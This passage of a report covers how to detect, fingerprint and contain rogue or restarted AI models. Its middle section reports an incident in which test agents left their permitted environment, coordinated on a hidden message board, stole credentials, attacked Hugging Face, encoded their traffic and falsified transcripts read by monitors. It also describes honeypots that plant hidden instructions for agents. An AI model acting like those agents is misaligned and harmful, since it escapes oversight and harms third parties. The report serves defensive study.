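Here the odds before the test are about 1 to 100,000, and the test multiplies them by 99, to about 1 to 1,000. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alarm, so the false-alarm rate matters far more.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
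| One test | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three independent tests, all positive | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |
| One test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Real tests are seldom independent. For example, a student who uses a prepaid card to run an unrestricted model for fun at three in the morning might fail all three. Combining tests would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

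Investigators can get better results by searching a smaller group. Suppose a developer reports the theft of a frontier model that needs dozens of GPUs, and only 2,000 of the million rentals are that large. If one of those is illicit, the original test will probably flag it along with about 20 legitimate rentals, few enough to check individually. Developers therefore make every cloud company's monitoring more useful when they report a theft quickly and say what hardware the model needs.

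### Network traffic

An internet provider or a company's network staff can see which machines exchange data, how much they send and when, even if the contents are encrypted. The transfer of a weights file stands out because of its size, but a thief can spread it over weeks. Sending 1 TB over 30 days requires an average of 3.1 megabits per second, less than many high-definition video streams. An alarm triggered only by sudden large uploads would miss this. An alarm based on each machine's total uploads over a week would be more likely to catch it, because the total would be more than 230 GB.

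Conversations with a remote model can also leave a recognisable pattern in network traffic. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so an observer sees a stream of small encrypted packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text. Services can obscure the pattern by padding the packets or sending several pieces together. At best, the pattern shows that somebody is using a language model, which millions of people do every day. If the model and its harness run on the same computer, this traffic never reaches the network.

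An agent that attacks other computers creates more suspicious traffic, such as repeated login attempts, but the commands it sends to the machines it has taken over can look ordinary. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents sent commands through public websites, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. These sites have good reputations, so filters that block disreputable addresses would not have stopped the commands. The agents also encoded their traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding it.

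### Requests to commercial models

A company that runs a model for customers is best placed to see what an agent is doing, because it receives the agent's instructions and the results of its earlier steps. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. A provider can also end the activity by closing the account. Text agents, which depend on somebody else's model, are the most likely to be detected this way.

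SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a case from August 2026 in which a decoy imitated a publicly accessible model server. Somebody added the decoy to a set of "free" model services, and a real coding agent then sent it a whole working session, so the decoy's operator could see the agent's history, file listings and available tools. Defenders could use similar decoys to catch text agents that have lost access to a commercial provider and are looking for a free replacement.

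Some malware calls a commercial model while it runs. Such a program normally needs an access key and instructions in ordinary language, and security researchers can search malware samples for both. The provider can then cancel the key, which disables every copy that relies on it. An attacker can make the key and instructions harder to find by having the program download them later. A program that runs a local model needs no key.

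Providers' screening also blocks legitimate users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the company's investigators tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. If a provider treated every blocked request as a sign of a rogue agent, it would have to investigate many people who were defending against such agents.

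### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract intruders. Nobody has a normal reason to log in, so a honeypot avoids most of the innocent activity that causes false alarms in the cloud. The remaining difficulty is distinguishing AI agents from people and from the simple automated programs that account for nearly all visits.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy that Palisade Research built to detect AI agents. The researchers hid instructions in the text that a visitor would see, such as the login message and the output of common commands. A simple program would ignore the instructions, but an AI agent might follow them. A person might also follow them, so the researchers measured how quickly the visitor responded. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically took less than 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type.

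In laboratory tests, instructions written as an important message diverted the agents every time, but attempts to get an agent to reveal its original instructions worked only 40% of the time. The researchers then put the decoy online at ten internet addresses and gave some of them domain names that suggested sensitive government systems. In about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents, about one per million interactions. One of the eight was probably a person, because it usually took more than four seconds between commands.

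By December 2025, the public results page for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

These low numbers do not show that AI attackers were rare. Reworr and Volkov point out that they watched a small part of the internet and did not imitate the specialised systems that a more sophisticated attacker might choose. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an online essay, argues that an autonomous rogue agent could already be running without anyone knowing.

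A rough calculation supports the essay's call for more decoys. The older and more common type of internet address has about 3.7 billion usable values. An agent that tried a million of them at random would have a 0.3% chance of reaching at least one of ten decoys, but a 93% chance of reaching at least one of 10,000. Agents that choose targets through search engines for internet-connected devices, where Palisade listed its decoys, might find one sooner, but an agent with a particular victim in mind might never visit one.

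Later decoys test for more than obedience to hidden instructions. A summary on daily.dev describes a decoy that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single address on Tor, a network that hides users' locations. The visitor switched between tools, extracted fake passwords from the web page's code and changed its strategy partway through. That behaviour fits an AI agent, but this is only one case, and a skilled person with a few scripts could do much the same.

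*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents are getting better at rejecting hidden instructions. Its decoys instead require a visitor to do something revealing to make progress. One server, for example, releases its access keys only after the visitor explains a planned change in writing. If an AI agent writes the explanation, the defender gets a text sample that can also help identify the model. However, agents can learn to avoid decoys. The paper cites an attack agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them.

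An old stored model may be easier to catch with hidden instructions than a new one. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and a stored model lacks that training unless somebody adds it. But a modern harness could filter out the instructions before they reach the model.

Decoys can also protect a real network from within. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* describes a tool that adds traps and fake passwords to a defender's systems. It protected all 11 practice machines in the researchers' tests, mostly without hidden instructions. Fake passwords are particularly useful for detection because no employee has a reason to use them, so any login attempt with one deserves investigation.

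### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face produced the most detailed public record of people trying to detect AI agents that were acting outside anyone's control. OpenAI was already running the models in a test, so the attack was not a reactivation. But a restarted model with similar abilities and a good harness would leave many of the same traces.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the agents, so the evidence about who noticed what comes mainly from the two companies.

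| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for security incidents did not recognise its significance |
| 27 June | An OpenAI alert showed a program probing many network connections | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
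| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security systems raised several alerts | Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | The companies linked their two investigations |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to its later technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the company says that connections between several alerts exposed the attack.

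Accounts differ on why this took so long. According to noze, nobody had given the alerts a high enough priority, so they were not connected during the attack. Anzenna, a security company, writes that the system did connect them but never paged anyone. In both accounts, the sensors worked but the warning was slow to reach a person. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

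OpenAI took longer, although it was running the models. Its alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had removed them. According to OpenAI, the alert came from separate activity, in which agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when it found passwords that Hugging Face had already replaced. Investigators at Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server.

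OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, 22 days before it began to stop the tests. Staff correctly traced the alert to AI agents communicating through the internal software service, but did not conclude that the agents were dangerous enough to stop. More sensors would not have corrected that judgement, but a rule requiring staff to pause any test in which agents leave their permitted environment might have.

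OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that another kind of monitoring would have caught the agents. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can check that reasoning for signs of cheating or hacking. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere but not on these tests. The company says the current version of its monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch an unfamiliar attack.

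Agents may also tamper with the records that monitors read. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. All of the falsification was on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors ultimately see.

The company struggled to find every running copy even after it knew what to look for. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the unreleased model's family had stopped. They then found another version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. If a developer can overlook a lightly used model on its own computers for six days during an emergency, a cloud company with thousands of customers could overlook one for much longer.

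The agents' behaviour suggests that fake credentials could have given an earlier warning. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and shared them with the other agents. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among the real ones, it could have received an alert when the agent tried it, a day before the break-in. OpenAI now plans to add decoys to its research systems.

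A victim of a stolen and restarted model would have less help than Hugging Face did. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning and search its own servers, but neither the developer nor the victim can do that with a model on a thief's computer. Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents had left logs on an outside machine. It used them to recover about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which it analysed with AI in hours rather than days.

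### Home computers and small models

A person who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid most of these forms of detection. They may have downloaded the file lawfully years ago, they do not rent a GPU, and no company receives their requests. A graphics card uses hundreds of watts when running a model, but also when running a video game. If the computer stays offline, there is no network traffic to examine.

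Some people make their models visible by accident. A badly configured installation of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, may accept requests from anyone on the internet. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a paper about decoys that imitate such installations, cites an internet-wide study of exposed ones. A scan of the internet can find a running model without its owner's help, but it misses models that accept requests only from the computer they run on, and it finds careless people more easily than people who are trying to hide.

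An agent running on the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment would need about 51 seconds to write a 20-token command, slow enough that Palisade's timing test would probably misclassify it as a person. Newer models that reason at length before each command could cause the same error on fast hardware.

Whether anyone notices a model running at home depends on what its owner does with it. If it attacks other computers, the victims can examine their logs. If it writes fraudulent emails, the messages reach spam filters and recipients, though the recipients may not know that an AI wrote them. A model that explains to its owner how to make a weapon need not contact anyone else, so its detection rate d in the simple model of risk is close to zero. The first person able to notice anything may be a supplier who receives an unusual order for dangerous materials.

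## Identifying the model and who started it

Once defenders notice a dangerous model running, they need to know which model it is, which stored copy it came from, and who or what started it. The text a model produces or its weights can show which model it is, but the records of a cloud company or a bank are more likely to reveal the person behind it.

### Asking an unknown model questions

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that few models correctly gave their own name and only one gave its exact version. Others named a rival's model, usually because their developers had trained them on its output. Phi-3-mini, for example, identified itself as GPT-4. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

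The tool LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. A good question gets very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its instructions. Harmful requests work well because models refuse them in distinctive words. The tool converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network compares the results with those of known models. LLMmap picked the right version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

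LLMmap did much worse in a later test, identifying the right model 37% of the time (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026, *AdaptPrint*). The researchers hid 12 models behind 18 sets of instructions, many of them typical of real services, and allowed 27 possible answers. Their own method was right 81% of the time, using three opening questions and a follow-up to each. The method asks about the service's own subject, gives each candidate model the first part of the answer, and compares each continuation with the rest of that answer. The right candidate usually produces the closest match, because a model tends to continue its own text much as it did before.

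The closest candidate may still not be an exact match. To check, an investigator can use a two-sample test, which compares many answers from the suspect model with many from a reference copy. In the version by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, both models receive the same 25 prompts and give about 10 answers to each. The distance between the reference copy P and the suspect Q is

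D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2s(P, Q)

where s is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions contain the same word fragment. If the models are identical, answers are as similar between the samples as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the investigator can shuffle the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate it.

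The test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a change such as compression, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked, for less than $1 each, 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

Fine-tuning also causes a mismatch, and a single pass through 1,000 examples is often enough. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out the suspected model, since somebody may have restarted it and trained it further.

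### Recognising a modified model

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, try to recognise a model's descendants from their answers. They add small typing errors to a question and measure how the answer changes. A fine-tuned model should react to each error much as its parent does. If rᵢ and qᵢ are the changes that error i causes in the two models, as lists of numbers, and r̄ and q̄ are the average changes, the score is

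τ = average of (rᵢ − r̄) · (qᵢ − q̄)

Subtracting the averages removes whatever a model does in response to almost any error. The method needs 200 answers from each model. Han and colleagues compared it with other methods on 149 models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says these include fine-tuned models, merged models and models with different instructions.

| Method | What it examines | Chance that a related pair scores above an unrelated one | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
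|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | The model's internal calculations | 90% | 63% |
| SetPrint | Answers | 78% | 40% |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 66% | 33% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 63% | 25% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the third column. Even SetPrint misses most related pairs at this false-alarm rate, and its result is better treated as a lead than as proof. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a suspect descends from a particular model, a positive result raises that to about 45%.

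### Attackers who answer no questions

An agent attacking a computer does not normally answer an investigator's questions. In 2026, Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that get around this by requiring the intruder to write something before it can continue. Some also require it to name its model, as if this were a normal part of connecting to the service.

In tests with 15 models, most agents gave their real name at some point, often along with false ones. An agent running Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names and gave its own only once. The researchers discard the names of retired models and obvious placeholders, then accept the first remaining name, which was right in 89% of runs. If no usable name remains, they compare the agent's writing with samples from known models. The combined method was right in 90% to 92% of runs, while comparing writing alone was right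 about half the time.

Writing is more useful for identifying a model when the agent lies about its name. In a smaller test, the researchers told six models to give a false name. The stated names were right in only 8% of runs, but the models' writing still identified them in 77%, compared with 81% without that instruction. Traces left by the harness, such as how long it waits for a slow command, identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

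### Tests of shared ancestry

Sometimes investigators have the file itself, because police have seized a drive or somebody has posted the weights online. If the file is unaltered, its hash is enough to identify it. For altered files, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models share an ancestor.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, small components whose order within a layer does not affect the output. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With only ten units, unrelated models would match perfectly about once in 3.6 million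 comparisons. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a perfect match by chance far less likely.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models built to the Llama 2 design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had copied it from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2. The test doesn't involve asking the models questions, but it requires both sets of weights, so a closed model's developer would have to cooperate.

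Someone can alter a file so that this test fails. A second test by the same researchers is harder to defeat and still identified related models after the researchers had retrained whole layers. Its false-alarm rate comes from experiments with 141 unrelated pairs rather than a mathematical proof. *SELF* (2025) reports that another weight-based fingerprint survived fine-tuning heavy enough to damage the model badly. However, Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot link a model trained from scratch to the model it imitates, because the two share no ancestry.

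Weights may also indicate who built an unfamiliar model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, reduce each weight matrix to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and compare how these numbers vary from layer to layer in two models. In tests on more than 110 pairs, similarity was generally highest for models with a shared ancestor, lower for models of different sizes from the same series, and lowest for unrelated models. The method could give investigators their first clue if a file leaks from a company that has not reported a theft.

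The fingerprint of a model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each would be only 560 numbers, which nobody could use to run the model. Before deleting a dangerous model, a developer could save these numbers and the model's answers to a standard set of questions, to help recognise a hidden copy later.

### Marks planted before release

A developer can also plant a mark in a model before releasing it. In the LLMmap paper, Pasquini and colleagues describe how extra training can make a model respond to certain secret questions in a recognisable way. The developer can later check a suspect model by asking it those questions.

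A few questions can be enough to identify a model. As an illustration, suppose the developer asks ten questions and requires at least four matches, and an unmarked model has a 1% chance of giving each expected answer. If the answers are independent, the chance of a false match is about two in a million. If each mark has a 50% chance of surviving later training, the developer would still recognise the model 83% of the time.

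Later changes to a model can deliberately or accidentally weaken its marks, and *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its marks against several common kinds of modification. Han and colleagues point out the more basic limitation that a developer cannot add marks to a model it has already released. Planted marks therefore cannot help identify an unmarked model that somebody downloaded in 2024 and restarts in 2030.

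### Which copy somebody restarted

If a million people download the same file, their copies are identical, so every fingerprint gives the same result for all of them. Fingerprinting can narrow the search only if someone has changed the copy. *FLIPS* (2026) uses a model's answers to distinguish its variants, and Chen and colleagues use model weights to compare models that share an ancestor but were then trained differently. If a restarted model matches a modified version that only 300 people downloaded, investigators have 300 people to look into instead of a million.

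A developer can trace an unchanged copy to its recipient only if it gave each recipient a slightly different file. *ZK-Trace* (2026) explains that proving who owns a model and identifying who received it are separate tasks, and that the second requires an identifier for each copy. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that developers of image models can typically encode each identifier by adjusting some weights, without retraining the model. Twenty marks, each either on or off, can distinguish just over a million recipients, although a practical code needs more in case some marks are damaged.

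The developer must also check who each recipient is, record which code they received and keep the record for as long as copies might survive. This is realistic for a closed model that a few cloud companies host, or for an open-weight model that only vetted testers have received. These records would also help a custodian show that a reappearing model did not come from its archive. But in a public release, every downloader would have to prove their identity and receive a separate file. File matching would also become harder, because a list of known hashes would need an entry for every recipient.

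Recipients might also combine their copies to hide the source of a leak. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) illustrates this with a film distributor who sends advance copies to reviewers. Each copy has a different codeword, with one letter hidden in each of several scenes. Reviewers who cooperate can mix scenes from their copies, so a simple code might identify nobody or an innocent person. A fingerprinting code is designed to identify at least one guilty reviewer as long as no more than a set number, c, cooperate. The distributor cannot count on identifying more than one, because the group could leak one member's copy unchanged. In Tardos codes, a widely used design, the length of the codeword grows roughly with the square of c, so protecting against 20 people takes a codeword about four times as long as protecting against 10.

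*BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks were not enough when recipients pooled their copies of a model. It also warns that earlier versions of a model may have weaker protection, so developers need to guard those checkpoints too.

Even a perfect code identifies only the recipient of a copy, who may not have restarted it. A thief could have taken the file, and if somebody posts it online, every downloaded copy will carry the original recipient's code.

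### Finding the operator

Naming a public model does little to identify its operator. Suppose there are a million suspects, spread evenly across 15 models and four harnesses. Identifying both the model and the harness still leaves about 17,000 suspects. The developer's nationality is also a poor clue, because American companies use Chinese open-weight models and an attacker could choose a model to mislead investigators.

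Identifying a closed model is more useful for finding who started it than identifying an open one. If the operator used the developer's service, the developer should have records of the account. If not, somebody probably obtained the weights without permission, and only a limited number of people had access to them.

Most of the evidence about an operator comes from outside the model. Clues such as the stolen passwords linked OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to identify the model. In another case, which Pasquini and colleagues cite, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent from logs and settings that an attacker had accidentally left exposed.

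Payment records can lead to whoever rented the computers, although a stolen card or hijacked account leads first to its owner. Timing can also narrow the search. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a cloud company's yearly rentals were large enough to run a stolen frontier model. If each lasted a week, about 38 would be running at any one time. If the company also knows which of those machines contacted the victim, it may need to check only one customer.

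Investigators can learn more by linking several attacks to the same person. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, simulated an attacker who sends malicious instructions to AI agents run by different teams in one organisation. A gateway shared by all the teams recorded the instructions and the agents' use of tools. The researchers' method, which used patterns of tool use and writing style, gave two sessions from the same campaign a higher score than two unrelated sessions 82% of the time. The timing of tool calls within a session added nothing in this test, though Park and colleagues think it might help with more detailed records.

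The method lets investigators pool clues from linked attacks, though it does not identify the attacker. If each attack has a 10% chance of exposing an account or an address, ten linked attacks have a 65% chance of exposing at least one.

Finding the computer doesn't always show who or what started the model. The computer's records may contain a person's login, a scheduled task or commands from another AI agent. A scheduled task that somebody set up years ago suggests an accident. If another agent gave the commands, investigators have to find out who started that agent. In Palisade's demonstration, investigators would have needed records from all three machines the model had taken over to trace the last copy, in India, back to Canada. If each machine's records had an independent 80% chance of surviving, the chance of a complete trail would be 51%.

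### How attribution changed officials' choices

Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran in 2025, showed how much a government's response could depend on who it thought was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with a total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the country. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

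| Suspected source | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Participants thought the United States could not mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. They therefore wanted a fast way to identify an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

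The exercise shows how much attribution would matter, but not whether a government could achieve it in time, because the organisers supplied the answer in the second stage. A real case might also fit more than one row of the table. If terrorists restarted a Chinese open-weight model on American servers and then lost control of it, evidence could point to China, terrorists and a rogue AI. Officials told only the model's name might choose the most dangerous response without good reason.

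### Registering agents and assigning liability

Some legal scholars want AI agents to carry identification before anything goes wrong. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a responsible person, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes one lasting agent from another, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. In their fictional example, FBI agents investigate a home network that AI agents had connected to a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

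Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI agents would run it, but identifiable people would own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Its actions would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate traceable to its owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and the A-corp could have to pay damages from its own property. Arbel and colleagues expect the risk of losing property to influence the agents, which would need it to pay for computing power. An agent restored from an old backup might still have a valid certificate, so certificates would need to expire.

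A rogue operator will not register, nor will an AI that has escaped everyone's control, and a model stored before the system began would have no certificate. Registration could still help, as number plates do, by making unregistered agents conspicuous. If no rogue agents had certificates, the absence of one would multiply the odds that an agent was rogue by 100 if 99% of legitimate agents had them, but would only double the odds if half did. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would be insufficient and discuss legal mandates.

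Even mandatory certificates would work only where someone checks them. A bank or cloud company could refuse to serve an agent without a certificate, but a person could still run a stored model at home without anyone's permission. An intruder could also take over a registered agent and act under its certificate, which would lead investigators to the agent's owner instead of the intruder.

Liability may be more useful against custodians, who are easier to find than rogue operators. A law could require a company to pay for harm caused by a copy that leaked from its archive, which would give it a reason to guard the file or delete it. A court would have to establish where the copy came from, and putting a different mark in each recipient's copy could help.

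If courts could trace only one leak in four, they would have to set damages at four times the harm for a company's expected payment to equal the harm. However, a company can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary fraud or damage to computers, but no insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions.

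## Responding to an incident when copies may survive

After defenders find a dangerous model running, they can shut down every copy they know about. They must then decide when to reopen networks and restart data centres, even though another copy may still be on a disk that nobody has searched.

### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework for incidents in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. If regaining control would be impossible, no response plan can help, so Gruetzemacher recommends taking precautions years earlier, such as fitting power stations with physical off switches that no hacker can bypass.

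The response starts with containment, which cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as the AI can no longer act freely. Neutralisation then removes the threat so that authorities can safely lift the emergency measures. Recovery repairs the damage done by the AI and by the response.

| Class | Typical containment measures |
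|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating particular systems, or closing a single data centre |
| 1 | Closing many data centres, restricting networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, over a wide area |

Authorities should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether.

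The framework also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and operators can reset the breaker soon afterwards. If an AI works against its operators, officials need to authorise each step separately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

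Lifting containment too early "resets the clock", in Gruetzemacher's phrase, because the threat may return at almost its original size. In a hypothetical example, a rogue AI hides its weights on other people's devices before containment and arranges to restart once the emergency measures end. The AI would need to plan far ahead and be very good at hacking or persuasion, and it might run very slowly after the restart.

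A person or a scheduled program could restart a copy even if the AI had not planned for it, so responders trying to neutralise copies have to account for people and routine software as well as the AI's own preparations.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. That is a serious gap when copies may survive, because the decision to lift containment depends on verification.

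### What three quiet years show

Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that one stored copy survived an incident. A surviving copy would restart at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, a hundred times the rate assumed in earlier examples, and defenders would notice every restart. Three years then pass without a restart.

A surviving copy would have stayed quiet for that long with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. If no copy survived, quiet was certain. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations:

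P(copy survives | quiet) = p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

Here p is the initial probability and t is the number of quiet years. With the numbers above, the result is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.5), or about 43%, so three quiet years lower the estimate by only seven percentage points.

Three years without a detection is much stronger evidence against a model that is actively copying itself than against a dormant one. If defenders had a 90% chance of finding an actively copying model each year, the chance of missing it for three years would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. An initial 50% estimate that it survives would then fall to about 0.1%.

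| What might survive | Chance of three quiet years if it does | Chance that it survives after them | Quiet years needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy, λ = 0.001 | 99.7% | 49.9% | 2,944 |
| Stored copy, λ = 0.1, half of restarts noticed | 86% | 46% | 59 |
| Stored copy, λ = 0.1, all restarts noticed | 74% | 43% | 29 |
| Active replicator, 90% found each year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3 |

Silence is stronger evidence against many copies than against a single one. If the investigators suspected twenty independent copies, each with a λ of 0.1, three quiet years would lower the probability that the copies exist from 50% to 0.25%. But if the copies were all waiting for the same signal, they would stay quiet together, and silence would be no stronger evidence against twenty copies than against one.

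Silence during containment may not be evidence that the copies are gone. A copy that restarts only after authorities relax their measures would stay silent until then, so the estimate would remain at 50% whether the measures lasted three months or thirty years. Authorities could learn more by reopening one network at a time and watching it closely. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests returning computers to service in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. A copy that stayed dormant until every restriction ended would still pass such a test.

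### How health agencies decide that a disease has gone

Polio programmes have worked on this problem for decades, because most infections cause no symptoms. Surveillance relies mainly on finding people with sudden paralysis. According to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, type 1 polio paralyses about one in 200 of the susceptible people it infects, and type 2 about one in 2,000. The chance that a chain of 1,000 infections would paralyse nobody is therefore 0.7% for type 1 and 61% for type 2.

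Health authorities certified the Americas free of indigenous wild polio in 1994, after three years of active surveillance found no cases. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* explains that a mathematical model supported the decision. Under the model, three years without a detected case gave 95% confidence that the virus was gone, if surveillance was perfect.

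Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) replaced the hypothetical populations of the early models with more realistic ones in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* gives the resulting wait as six months to three years for 95% confidence that transmission has stopped, depending on local conditions such as immunity. Real surveillance misses some cases, which lengthens the wait. Sensitive environmental testing may shorten it, because it can find the virus without anyone falling ill.

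Gaps in surveillance can make a lack of reports misleading. In 2016 wild polio appeared in Borno, in northeast Nigeria, almost two years after the country's previous case. The virus probably belonged to a lineage last detected there in 2013. Civil unrest had kept vaccinators and surveillance teams out of parts of the state for several years, so the lack of reported cases there was little evidence that the virus was gone.

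The three-year rule works for polio because the virus has to keep infecting people to survive in a population, so surveillance has repeated chances to find it. The active replicator in the table is similar in this way. A stored model can survive without doing anything, so a fixed waiting period based on the polio rule would give false confidence.

Ebola is a closer match because the virus can persist in the bodies of people who have recovered. *Systematic Review of Important Viral Diseases in Africa* reports that Guinean authorities learned of three probable Ebola deaths 76 days after the World Health Organization had declared the country's epidemic over. The new cluster grew to seven confirmed and three likely cases, and eight people died. Investigators first suspected a wild animal, but genetic sequencing pointed to a survivor who had passed on the virus sexually about 470 days after falling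 ill, according to *Ebola Virus Persistence in Immune-Privileged Niches*.

In 2021 Guinea had another Ebola epidemic. *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection* reports that the virus had barely changed from the 2014–2016 strain, which strongly suggests that it had persisted in a survivor for about six years. Virologists used the same kind of evidence to trace the 1977 influenza virus to storage. Investigators could likewise compare a reappearing AI model with the one they shut down, if they had kept a fingerprint of the original.

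Viral genetic material can remain detectable in Ebola survivors who are no longer infectious, so a positive test does not show that a survivor can infect anyone. Similarly, finding a weights file on a disk proves that a copy exists but not that anyone will restart it. *Public Health Program for Decreasing Risk for Ebola Virus Disease Resurgence* (Keita, Keita et al., 2020) describes a programme Guinea set up to reduce the risk of resurgence from survivors. Health authorities can declare an epidemic over and still watch for its return.

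### Removing copies, replacing machines and keeping watch

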